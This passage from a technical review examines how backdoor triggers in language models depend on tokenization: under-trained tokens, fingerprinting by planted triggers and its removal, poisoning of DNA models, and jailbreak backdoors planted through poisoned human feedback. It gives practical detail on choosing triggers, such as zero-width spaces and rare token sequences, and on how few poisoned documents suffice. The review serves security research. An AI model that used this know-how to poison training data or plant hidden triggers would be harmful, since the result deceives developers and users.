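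A string can enter a vocabulary even if it appears in only one document, because BPE counts total occurrences regardless of how many documents contain them. The training data for the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of code models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens. Several long ones came from a single document that repeats an unspaced "Lorem ipsum" string to show how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens in Swiss German dialect came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game.

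BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps both parts of every pair it merges. GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome" and the longer username " TheNitromeFan", and Llama 2 has " gepublic", a piece of the Dutch word "gepubliceerd" ("published"). The late merges may waste the most vocabulary entries. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers trained on the same corpus, with identical entries in the first 90% of the vocabulary. One filled the remaining 10% by ordinary BPE and the other with multi-word strings. In one-billion-parameter models trained with each, ordinary BPE left far more tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens that never appeared in training.

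Some single-byte tokens can never be useful. For example, valid UTF-8 never contains the bytes 0xF5 to 0xFF, so a vocabulary with all 256 bytes has tokens that never appear in valid text. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have a byte token for 0x65, the letter "e", but their tokenizers always use the ordinary "e" token instead. A different problem affects GPT-2, where almost all the ASCII control characters, including the tab, appear untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that the tokenizer does not apply to users' input.

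Finally, developers reserve tokens as placeholders so that later users can define them without changing the vocabulary. AI21's model Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens. Errors also add untrained tokens. For example, Cohere gave Command R over 1,400 emoji tokens that its tokenizer never outputs.

### Detecting them from the embeddings

Token counts from the training data would show which tokens are under-trained, but developers seldom publish them. Land and Bartolo instead score tokens using the model's embedding tables, and the right score depends on whether the model has separate tables for input and output.

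If the tables are separate, only weight decay changes the input embedding of a token that never occurs. It multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps shrink it to about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%, of its starting length. Under-trained tokens therefore stand out by the small norm (length) of their input embeddings:

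$$s_i=\lVert E_{\text{in},i}\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j E_{\text{in},ij}^{2}}$$

Here *E*<sub>in,i</sub> is the row for token *i* and *j* runs over its coordinates.

The norm is less informative if one table serves both purposes, because clean text then moves every row. For a token that is never the correct next token, each of these updates pushes the row away from the model's current output vector. All unused tokens receive nearly the same pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo find that direction from a set *R* of *n* tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They average the output embeddings of these tokens and calculate each token's cosine distance from the average:

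$$\bar{u}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in R}u_k\qquad\qquad d_i=1-\frac{u_i\cdot\bar{u}}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar{u}\rVert}$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is the output row for token *i*, and *ū* is the average of the rows in *R*. A row that points in the same direction as *ū* has distance 0, whatever its length, and a perpendicular row has distance 1. The lower the score, the more likely the token is under-trained.

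Either score produces a ranking but no cutoff, so Land and Bartolo confirm the candidates by prompting the model. They take the 2% of tokens with the lowest scores, leaving out partial UTF-8 tokens and tokens that the tokenizer never outputs. They then try three prompts on each candidate:

- A text describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows about twenty identical examples with the token.
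- A user asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the assistant quotes the queried string before answering.
- The token simply appears several times in a row.

All three prompts make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

The developers of OLMo shared their token counts, so the scores could be tested directly against them. The scores tracked the counts across ten orders of magnitude, from tokens absent from the training data to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on 49,575 of OLMo's tokens, and 191 failed. The 2% of tokens with the smallest input norms included 175 (92%) of the 191, and rankings by output embedding found 177 to 179 of them.

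The norm of a token's input embedding depends on how the developer applied weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only the weights used at each step, so the embeddings of unused tokens did not shrink to zero, but a low norm still predicted under-training well. An early version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on the output embeddings. Every model in the study used BPE, and the results may differ for unigram vocabularies, which have no tokens left over from intermediate merges.

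### Why counts differ so much

The check usually confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, it confirmed 556 of 128,256 tokens, or 0.4%. Qwen1.5 32B had the highest share, 1.6%, with 2,450 tokens. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800, so the count depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo test at most 2% of the vocabulary, so no result can exceed that share. In Qwen1.5 32B, the check confirmed 83% of the candidates, so there are probably more under-trained tokens among those not tested.

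Later studies report much higher figures. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* reports 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models that use three tokenizers between them, or 4.3% of the tokenizers' combined entries. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary in ten more recent models.

These studies classify a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it, or state how many characters it has. Spelling and counting depend on characters, which a subword model does not receive as input, so it can fail on a word it otherwise handles well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, spelled "hierarchy" as h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y. If only the repetition task counts, the shares of glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues report fall to between 7% and 10%.

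Even then, the test is much stricter than the one in *Fishing for Magikarp*. It asks for the string in a single prompt and requires a byte-for-byte match, so dropping a leading space could count as a failure. Land and Bartolo give the model three prompts full of examples and accept any token that reaches a probability of 1% in one of them. The behavioral tests also cover the whole vocabulary, including partial UTF-8 tokens, which are hard to repeat because they are not complete characters.

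A high failure rate therefore does not mean that many tokens are rare enough to be good triggers. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* found that failing tokens made up, on average, 3.4% of the tokens in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and 2.1–2.2% of those in two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. An attacker who chose a trigger from the failing tokens could easily pick one that appears thousands of times in clean data. The embedding scores are a better guide because they track how often a token occurred in training.

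### Which tokens typed text can produce

Land and Bartolo test whether text can produce a token by decoding the token to a string, encoding the string again, and comparing the token IDs. If the IDs differ, the token is unreachable. An attacker can write that string in a poisoned document, but the victim's tokenizer will turn it into other tokens, and the model will learn nothing about the unreachable one. Unreachable tokens are useful only to an attacker who controls training and can supply token IDs directly.

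| Kind of token | Example | Can typed text produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Byte absent from valid UTF-8 | F5 | No |
| Redundant byte | 65, where "e" has its own token | No |
| Entry blocked by a configuration error | The added emoji in Command R | No |
| Reserved placeholder or control token | A marker for padding | Only if the software accepts it as plain text |
| Partial UTF-8 token | E0 A4, part of a Devanagari letter | Only next to certain characters |
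| Merge leftover | " TheNitrome" | Yes, unless the text continues with "Fan" |
| Rare complete string | " müſſen" in Gemma | Yes |

Control tokens are a borderline case. Many systems strip or split them in user input, but some do not. Land and Bartolo found that some models had apparently learned from control tokens unintentionally included in their training text. They suspect that code repositories and guides about language models mention control tokens, and that the tokenizers encoded these mentions as real ones.

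Merge leftovers are the most relevant to small edits. In an example from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Text-Davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when "The" and "Nitrome" were separate words. When the space was removed, the tokenizer output the single token "TheNitrome", and the model started to discuss curry dishes.

A typo inside a word exposes a leftover token only if the neighboring letters don't merge with part of it first. GPT-NeoX and Pythia have an under-trained token " taxp", presumably left over from "taxpayer". The misspelling "taxpyer" would probably not produce it, because "py" is a much more common pair and merges earlier, giving tax|py|er. Inserting a non-letter character is more reliable. A hyphen or zero-width space after "taxp" ends the chunk there, so the tokenizer encodes " taxp" on its own and, because the token passes the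 round-trip test, produces the leftover token. With a zero-width space, a reader would still see "taxpayer".

The first character of a chunk can matter too. GPT-4's tokenizer allows a chunk to start with one punctuation mark, and its vocabulary includes the under-trained token "$PostalCodesNL". If a space comes before the dollar sign, the tokenizer splits the string differently and no longer produces that token.

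Some rare complete strings look like common words. Gemma's " müſſen" is the German word "müssen" ("must") written with the long s, an old letter form that resembles an "f". Replacing both s's in "müssen" with the long s therefore produces a single under-trained token, whereas putting a Cyrillic letter in an English word usually splits it into familiar fragments. Which words can be changed this way depends on the vocabulary.

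Failures on under-trained tokens can unintentionally reveal which vocabulary a model uses, even when the developer keeps the tokenizer secret. Land and Bartolo asked commercial models to copy lists of strings exactly. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with evidence from a leak that it may have been based on Llama 2 70B.

### Fingerprints as a direct test

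A developer can also create a fingerprint on purpose by training the model to give a secret response to a secret trigger. The developer can later send the trigger to a suspect model to see whether it is a copy. This is a backdoor with a legitimate use. As with an attacker's backdoor, the model should learn the fingerprint quickly, keep it through further training, and not give the secret response to other inputs.

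*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses triggers that mix classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". Ten such triggers all have the same response, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The training set also includes 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, to stop the model from responding with nonsense to every prompt.

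*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaced these triggers with under-trained tokens, found with a version of Land and Bartolo's cosine distance. The trigger is a sequence of 11 to 15 such tokens, and the response is a sequence of five. The model trains on only this pair, for 30 passes. Cai and colleagues compared the method with the form of Instructional Fingerprinting that adjusts all of the model's parameters. They also ran a control that used the same recipe with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

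| Model | Training time, Instructional Fingerprinting | Training time, UTF | False positives, Instructional Fingerprinting | False positives, UTF | False positives, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25 min | 6 min | 65.6% | 5.6% | 92.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 30 min | 6 min | 83.4% | 2.8% | not learned |
| AmberChat 7B | 40 min | 15 min | 24.8% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 min | 26 min | 0% | 0% | not learned |

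UTF and Instructional Fingerprinting both made all four models give the secret response to the trigger. The control worked on Llama 2 and AmberChat but failed on Vicuna and Gemma.

UTF trains faster because it has one pair to learn and no ordinary examples. The under-trained tokens are not the reason, since the control took exactly as long as UTF.

To measure false positives, Cai and colleagues sent each model 500 random sequences drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and counted how often it gave the secret response. A sequence of about 13 such tokens has a 77% chance of containing none of the 2% that count as under-trained, so the test would miss a model that had learned to respond to any run of under-trained tokens. The control's trigger is also drawn from the whole vocabulary, so a control model that had learned to respond to any jumble of tokens would give the secret response almost every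 time. Drawing the guesses from the under-trained tokens would have tested UTF more fairly. It would also have been realistic, since anybody with the model's weights can compute the list of these tokens. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest user who knows the method could search for the trigger more easily.

To measure persistence, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the fingerprinted Llama 2 model on each of four datasets, with up to 200,000 examples of mathematics, instructions or conversation. The fingerprint survived all four. They report the same outcome for Vicuna and AmberChat, without figures. However, each model had only one trigger, so a 100% success rate means only that this trigger worked, and they did not repeat the persistence test with random tokens.

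*Instructional Fingerprinting* reports mixed results on whether fingerprints survive fine-tuning on ordinary data. The full-parameter version kept 32–44% of its fingerprints in ten models and 78% in an eleventh. When the trigger was part of a natural dialogue, that version kept 75% in one of 12 fine-tuned models and 100% in the rest. A version that adds a small extra network kept all of its fingerprints, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to check for them.

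### Attempts to remove fingerprints

A fingerprint that persists through ordinary fine-tuning may not survive deliberate removal. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the fingerprints of UTF, Instructional Fingerprinting and a third method from three models without knowing the triggers. A short round of additional training on fewer than 1,000 examples reduced the fingerprints' success rates from 100% to 0%, and the models kept most of their general ability.

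This result also suggests that the backdoor is stored at least partly in the layers that process every input. The additional training used general dialogue data, which probably contained few or none of UTF's trigger tokens, so their input embeddings probably changed little. The fingerprint still disappeared, so the training must have changed those shared layers.

Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, combined the outputs of several models without changing the models themselves. This suppressed most or all of the secret responses, because only one of the models had learned any given fingerprint. They tested Instructional Fingerprinting and two other methods, but not UTF. For comparison, they also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which removed none of the fingerprints. The three methods do not depend on under-trained tokens,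 so a fingerprint can resist ordinary fine-tuning without using such tokens.

### Under-training or mere absence

Under-trained tokens could make good triggers because their embeddings carry little earlier learning and normal text rarely contains them. A random sequence of familiar tokens has only the second property, so the control in UTF is the closest thing to a test of the first. The random sequences failed on two of four models, which suggests that under-training helps. But each model had only one trigger and one response, and the response changed along with the trigger. A response made of familiar tokens in a strange order may be harder to produce, which could explain the failures regardless of the trigger's embeddings.

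Other results show that well-trained tokens are enough for a persistent trigger. *Instructional Fingerprinting* notes that the pieces of its triggers occur in some or all of the datasets used for later fine-tuning, so their embeddings do change. The paper attributes the fingerprint's persistence to the rarity of the whole sequence. It also tested "cf", one of the rare strings from the attack on BERT by Kurita and colleagues, as a fingerprint trigger. After fine-tuning, "cf" no longer worked in ten of the eleven models and had a 6% success rate in the other. The compared triggers differed in length and wording, but the result shows that a single rare token does not always persist as a trigger.

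Whether a trigger survives fine-tuning also depends on the response it is paired with. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 1,024 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary English text as triggers, and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. When the responses were random tokens, 39.8% of the fingerprints survived. When they were plausible but unlikely continuations, chosen from just outside the top 80% of next-token probability, 97.1% survived. Training on these continuations requires a smaller change to the model, which may make the fingerprints easier to retain. With random responses, triggers made of random tokens lasted longer than English ones. Nasery and colleagues suggest that later fine-tuning on ordinary text hardly changes how the model handles such unusual inputs.

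There is good evidence here that triggers last partly because they are absent from normal text. Under-training plausibly helps them last longer, but this has been only weakly tested. A better experiment would compare under-trained and familiar tokens in sequences of equal length, with the same response, over many random draws. Under-trained tokens also have a drawback for an attacker, because a defender can compute a short list of them from the model's weights and search for them in the training data, but a rare sequence of common tokens would not be on that list.

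## Rare sequences made of common tokens

Most character-level triggers contain no under-trained token, because an altered word usually breaks into common fragments. For example, "newset" splits into new|s|e|t, and clean text keeps updating the embeddings of all four tokens. A model cannot attach the attacker's behavior to any one of these tokens without disturbing its normal behavior, so it has to learn to respond to the combination.

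If each fragment makes up one in every thousand tokens, the whole four-token sequence would occur naturally about 0.1 times in 100 billion tokens, while "t" alone would occur 100 million times. Suppose an attacker adds 250 documents that each contain "newset" once. The attacker's continuation would follow "t" only 0.00025% of the time, too rarely to have much effect on a prediction based on that token alone, but it would follow the full sequence almost every time.

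### Two models of DNA

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, found that one DNA-generating model learned such a combination and another did not. DNA is in effect text in a four-letter alphabet (A, C, G and T). One model, a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, reads each letter as a token. The other, an 800-million-parameter model of the GENERator family, reads blocks of six letters, and the 4,096 possible blocks make up almost its entire vocabulary.

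Koilakos and colleagues trained both models from scratch with three triggers, one per training run. The TATA box is a motif that helps mark where genes start. The CTCF motif is a binding site for a protein that helps organize how DNA folds. The third trigger was a nullomer, a sequence that occurs nowhere in the training data. To make a poisoned example, they took a stretch of real DNA, inserted the trigger at a random position and overwrote the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters with a fixed payload. The payload was a long run of A's for the TATA box and the CTCF motif, and a short repeating pattern for the nullomer.

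DNA has no spaces, so its six-letter tokens depend on where the first one starts. The TATA trigger ACGCCTATATAT splits into ACGCCT|ATATAT if it begins on a token boundary. With one extra G in front, it becomes GACGCC|TATATA and a leftover T. Koilakos and colleagues therefore always placed triggers on a token boundary, in both training and testing. An attacker who uploads sequences to a public database could not be sure of this alignment.

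They then prompted each model with 50 stretches of real DNA that ended in the trigger, 50 stretches without it, and 15 copies of the trigger alone. They counted an output as an activation only if it reproduced the payload exactly. The table shows how much of the training data they had to poison up to each point in training.

| Trigger | Evo 2 (single letters) | GENERator (six-letter tokens) |
|---|---|---|
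| CTCF motif | 80% activation by about 0.6% poisoned | 80% by about 0.55% |
| Nullomer | 80% by about 0.69% | 80% by about 0.80% |
| TATA box | 76% at 0.63%, over 92% from 0.76% | no activation at any dose up to 2% |

No trigger had a detectable effect at doses below about 0.35%, and neither model got noticeably worse at ordinary DNA. These doses favor the attacker because the poisoned examples became more frequent toward the end of training, when little clean data was left to dilute them.

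The nullomer was the only trigger with no natural occurrences, yet it needed the largest dose in both models that learned it. This is weak evidence against the idea that rarity makes a trigger easier to learn, because the nullomer's payload was also harder to learn than a run of A's.

### Why the TATA box failed

The six-letter model reads the TATA trigger as two tokens, and the second, ATATAT, is the third most frequent block in its training data. It occurs about 31 million times and is usually followed by another ATATAT. Koilakos and colleagues compare using it to choosing "the" as a trigger in English. They express the competition as an exposure ratio:

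$$\rho=\frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{nat}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>adv</sub> is the number of poisoned examples of the trigger and its payload, and *N*<sub>nat</sub> is the number of natural occurrences of the trigger's last token. Their ratio is the *m*/*n* of the counting estimate, except that the natural count covers the last token instead of the whole trigger. For the TATA box, there are about 27,000 poisoned examples and 31 million natural occurrences.

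| Trigger | Six-letter tokens | Exposure ratio | Poisoned share of the last token's occurrences | Median payload probability after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | ACGCCT ATATAT | 8.70×10⁻⁴ | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| CTCF motif | GGCCAC CAGGGG GCGCTA | 4.46×10⁻³ | 0.44% | 99.9% |
| Nullomer | GGGACT TTCCGG GACTTT CCGGGA | 3.94×10⁻³ | 0.39% | 99.8% |

The payload probability is the probability the poisoned model gives to the payload's first token directly after the trigger. Only the failed trigger has a ratio below 10⁻³. The ratios imply that the last tokens of the two successful triggers each occur six or seven million times, only about five times less often than ATATAT. Koilakos and colleagues describe the last token of the CTCF motif as three orders of magnitude rarer than ATATAT, but that is true only of its rank, about 1,000th compared with third for ATATAT.

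The ratio is informative only if the model's prediction depends on the last token, so Koilakos and colleagues tested this on the clean model. In each of the 50 prompts ending in a trigger, they replaced one trigger token at a time with ten random tokens of similar frequency. They measured how much the next-token prediction changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction stays the same.

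- For the TATA box, replacing ATATAT moved the prediction by 0.295 and replacing ACGCCT by 0.107.
- For the CTCF motif, the three tokens gave 0.113, 0.155 and 0.217, from first to last.
- For the nullomer, all four tokens gave between 0.64 and 1.12, and the largest effect came from the third.

Their explanation is that the model predicts what follows the TATA trigger mostly from ATATAT, so 31 million natural examples outweigh the 27,000 poisoned ones. The model could learn an exception for ATATAT after ACGCCT, but it pays too little attention to ACGCCT to do so.

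### The last token is not enough

By the same counts, the two successful triggers should fail too. If the six-letter model saw only the last token, the payload could follow the CTCF motif with a probability of about 0.44%, the poisoned share in the table, plus a small natural rate. By this estimate, even an 80% share would take four poisoned examples for each natural occurrence, and the attack had one for about every 220. The poisoned model gave the payload a probability of 99.9%, so it must have used the earlier tokens.

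The TATA result, by contrast, is close to what a model that ignored the earlier token would produce. In clean data, AAAAAA follows ATATAT 0.16% of the time. The poisoned examples raise that to about 0.25%, and the measured median was 0.21%.

The single-letter model is even stronger evidence against the last-token count. Each of its training examples is 8,192 letters long and contains each letter roughly 2,000 times. When 0.69% of the examples contain a trigger, the exposure ratio is about 3×10⁻⁶, roughly 250 times lower than the ratio that failed. All three triggers still worked. The last letter alone predicts little, so a model that reads single letters has to use a longer context. The `<SUDO>` trigger tested by Souly and colleagues is similar evidence from text. It probably ends in a token as common as a closing bracket, yet 250 documents were enough to make it work.

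A low exposure ratio is therefore a warning sign only where the last token alone leads the model to a confident prediction, as ATATAT does because it tends to repeat. The token-replacement test fits this reading imperfectly. The earlier token of the TATA box, the trigger that failed, mattered about as much (0.107) as the first token of the CTCF motif (0.113), a trigger the model did learn. The CTCF motif had two earlier tokens and the TATA box only one, so the trigger's length may explain the failure just as well as the frequency of its last token. The test also used the clean model, and training on poisoned data could change which tokens the model relies on.

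The comparison between the two models is even weaker evidence about tokenization, because nearly everything else differed too. GENERator had eight times as many parameters as Evo 2, a different architecture, and a TATA trigger two letters shorter. It was trained on 132 billion letters, compared with 23.6 billion for Evo 2, and only on genes from complex organisms, whereas Evo 2's training data also included bacteria and viruses. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on the same DNA with both tokenizers, or give the model with six-letter tokens a two-token trigger that ends in a rarer block.

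### Order, completeness and distance

If a model learns the combination of tokens, changing their order should break the trigger. *BadEngram* (2026) attacked a language model with an added memory that looks up short token sequences. The exact trigger worked in 96.60% of cases, and moving it elsewhere in the prompt lowered the rate by less than three percentage points. Reversing its tokens reduced the rate to 0.12%, and shuffling them reduced it to 0.08%. A five-token prefix of the trigger still worked in 79.75% of cases, so the attack depended on token order but did not need every token. This architecture is built to store sequences, so an ordinary model may be less sensitive to order.

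Models differ in how much of a trigger they need. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" flipped the sentiment label in 99.23% of cases, but "seriously" alone did so in only 20.94%, and keeping more of the words raised the rate. When Koilakos and colleagues changed one random letter of the trigger in the DNA models, Evo 2's backdoor still activated in 40% of cases for the CTCF motif and 26% for the nullomer. GENERator's activated in 54% and 86%, although one changed letter turns a whole six-letter token into a different token. The nullomer has four tokens, so three correct ones were evidently enough most of the time.

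The share of poisoned examples can also affect how closely a sequence must match the trigger. Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on medical DNA data and poisoned increasing shares of the CTCF sites in it. When they poisoned 10% of the sites, the exact motif activated the backdoor in 76% of cases, and natural near-matches almost never did. When they poisoned every site, the training data had no clean CTCF sites from which the model could learn the difference. The exact motif then activated the backdoor in 99.6% of cases, and near-matches did in 32%.

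In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger with its tokens separated. They trained three open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on text-classification tasks, inserting "James Bond" into 150 examples with the wrong label. At test time they put up to 20 unrelated tokens between the two names. They also trained versions with additional two-token triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose embeddings were either very close to those of "James Bond" or further away. The table gives the attack success rates for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

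| Tokens between "James" and "Bond" | "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

An unrelated pair of names gave the wrong label in about 20% of cases, and "James" or "Bond" alone did so in a little over 40%. So in the model trained on one trigger, the pair lost its extra effect after three tokens, leaving only the weaker effect of each name. Swapping the names also reduced the success rate sharply. Qwen 2.5 showed nearly the same pattern.

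Training on very similar triggers removed the dependence on distance. The extra poisoned data cannot be the whole reason, because training on less similar triggers did not help. Training on very similar triggers also made the backdoor less precise. "James" alone now activated it in 70.9% of cases, so ordinary text that mentions a James would set it off far more often.

The fragments of a word altered with a typo or homoglyph are always adjacent, so an attacker doesn't have to place them together.

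### Length against frequency

Triggers with more tokens tend to contain rarer ones, which makes the effects of token count and rarity hard to separate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied them one at a time in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned three models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) on 10,000 Java functions to write one-sentence summaries. The trigger was a line of code that would print a word but never runs, because its condition is `1 < 0`. The poisoned models summarized any function containing that line with a sentence chosen by the attacker.

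The frequency experiment changed only the printed word. It tested 96 words that each occur in 0.1% to 1% of the functions, with ten poisoned functions per run. Rarer words gave higher attack success, but the correlations were modest, at −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. The squared correlations show that frequency accounts for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation between words. The CodeT5+ correlation was not statistically significant, probably because almost every word worked on that model. Six Greek letters and emoji that never occur in the training data beat the average in 17 of 18 runs. In 16 of those 18 runs, no clean function set off the backdoor.

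These correlations come from a narrow range of fairly uncommon words, so they do not contradict the large differences between "charter" and "the" in *BFClass*. The rest of the line was also an unusual sequence in every run, so the model could have learned that sequence instead of the printed word.

The length experiment varied the number of printed words from one to ten, using words that were about equally common. Success rates did not differ significantly between neighboring lengths, but triggers with six to ten added words clearly outperformed those with one to five. With five poisoned functions, the average success rate for CodeT5+ rose from 2.4% to 29.6%. The rarity of individual tokens cannot explain this increase, because it was held constant. A longer sequence gives the model more to recognize, and each added word makes the sequence less likely to occur by chance. However, the longer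 triggers all added words from the same ten-word list in the same order, so one word late in the list that was especially easy to learn could account for part of the gain.

In the same experiments, the attack worked best when the attacker repeated one exact sequence. With 20 poisoned functions among 300,000, a fixed line worked in 82.9% of cases on CodeT5. Varying the numbers and words within a set pattern worked in 51.8%, and generating a new comment for each function worked in under 2%. Longer training can also weaken the attack when there are few poisoned examples. With five poisoned functions, the success rate on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four passes through the data to about 25% after ten. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to memorize the five functions whole and no longer recognized the trigger in new code.

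If a trigger contains one rare token among common ones, the model can ignore the rest of the sequence and rely on the rare token. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared triggers with and without a rare token by poisoning LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. When the trigger contained a rare token, the model tied the behavior to that token and responded to other phrases containing it. Without a rare token, the model learned a longer pattern and responded only to close variants of the trigger. Average attack success was 0.79 for these triggers and 1.00 for those with a rare token, given the same number of poisoned examples. The backdoor without a rare token is less reliable but harder to detect, because a defender who tried a wide range of suspicious phrases would find the rare-token backdoor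 and miss this one.

Splitting a trigger into more tokens does not always make it stronger. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested nine long English words, which a tokenizer splits into one to nine tokens, as triggers in a pretrained model that was later fine-tuned. The weak triggers were the three- and five-token words on Amazon reviews and the two- and nine-token words on Twitter posts, so strength did not consistently rise or fall with the number of tokens. These words were spelled correctly, and the model had seen their fragments together before.

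De Muri and colleagues compared ways of choosing a trigger's tokens, including tokens absent from the distillation data, and found that the backdoor generally transferred better through distillation when the tokens were more frequent.

### Clusters of invisible characters

Sequences of altered characters can be used to protect text. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hide marks in documents so that an author can later check whether somebody fine-tuned a model on them. Each mark consists of invisible characters in two parts, a cue and a reply. It works like a backdoor with a harmless output, because a model trained on the marked documents tends to write the reply when a prompt contains the cue.

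In preliminary experiments, single invisible characters scattered through the text gave weak detection, though they report no figures. They therefore grouped the characters into clusters of four and inserted one cluster every few words. They argue that a model may treat a shorter cluster as noise, while the end of a longer one loses its connection to the ordinary words before it. The full mark has eight clusters, five for the cue and three for the reply, drawn from 121 invisible characters.

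A cluster of invisible characters becomes a longer sequence of tokens. In a test of 130 invisible characters with ten tokenizers, 105 of them added four tokens each in Mistral 7B's tokenizer, presumably one for each byte. Four such characters make a run of 16 tokens, nearly all of them bytes that also form parts of other characters. A single character gives the model only four tokens to distinguish from stray symbols. GPT-4o's tokenizer has shorter encodings for some of the characters, but 64 of the 130 still added four tokens.

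They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on 1,000 documents and varied how many contained the trigger. The table shows how often the models wrote the complete reply when a prompt contained the trigger.

| Marked documents | Poems, Llama 2 | Poems, Mistral | News, Llama 2 | News, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 75.3% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 29.8% |
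| 50 | 81.5% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 77.2% |

Each mark appeared in training more often than the number of documents suggests, because a typical poem repeats it about ten times and a news article about 46 times. Adding unmarked documents until the marked ones made up only 0.25% of the data did not consistently reduce the rates. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

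To decide whether a model had trained on a collection, Li, Eichler and colleagues compared the real mark with 99 random marks that nobody had used. They detected the real mark in 29 of the 30 combinations of mark, model and dataset (96.7%), with no false positives. The one failure was a mark that Mistral never reproduced after training on news. Across more than 100,000 prompts, none of the unused marks produced its reply, so the models had learned particular sequences of invisible characters rather than responding to invisible characters in general.

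Marks of this kind would usually remain in a training set after cleaning. Of six reconstructed pipelines for cleaning web data, five removed none of the 130 characters and the one for The Pile removed seven. The experiments cover only fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, and Li, Eichler and colleagues expect the signal to be weaker in pretraining. They give no measurements for clusters of two or three characters, so the experiments show that four characters are enough but not whether two or three would be.

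### Seven strings with similar results

An experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) seems to show that the choice of trigger hardly matters. Rando and Tramèr attacked the training stage in which people compare a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. They added a trigger to the end of some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that the reward model would score harmful answers higher whenever the trigger was present.

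Their usual trigger was "SUDO". They repeated the experiment on 7-billion-parameter reward models with six others: a dollar sign (a single token), the made-up string "chuela2502", a jumble of digits and punctuation, "BeHarmfulNow", a row of question marks, and "SuperGodModeActivated". Accuracy on clean and triggered prompts followed similar trends for all seven, and they conclude that the attack works regardless of the string. The dollar sign and the row of question marks are made of very common tokens, so this result is evidence against the idea that triggers need rare tokens.

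The comparison of seven strings is weaker evidence against the importance of a rare sequence. The trigger always stood at the end of the prompt, where a lone dollar sign is unusual even though the token is common. In the *BFClass* experiments, too, a misplaced "the" could become a trigger. The number of poisoned examples was also high. The lowest poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr list for "SUDO" is 0.5%, or 212 poisoned comparisons, and it cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues found differences between triggers at five or ten poisoned examples, but all their trigger types exceeded 95% success once the rate passed 0.5%. A test with a few dozen poisoned examples could separate the seven strings where a test with hundreds does not.

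## Byte-level and tokenizer-free models

Many of the triggers in these experiments worked as unusual sequences of common tokens. An attacker targeting a model that reads raw bytes has few other options, because the model's vocabulary consists of the 256 byte values and perhaps a few control symbols. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) name robustness to noisy text as an early reason for building such models, and tests mostly support this. That robustness may not extend to planted triggers, and the models' input layers give some reason to doubt that it does.

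### Plain bytes and characters

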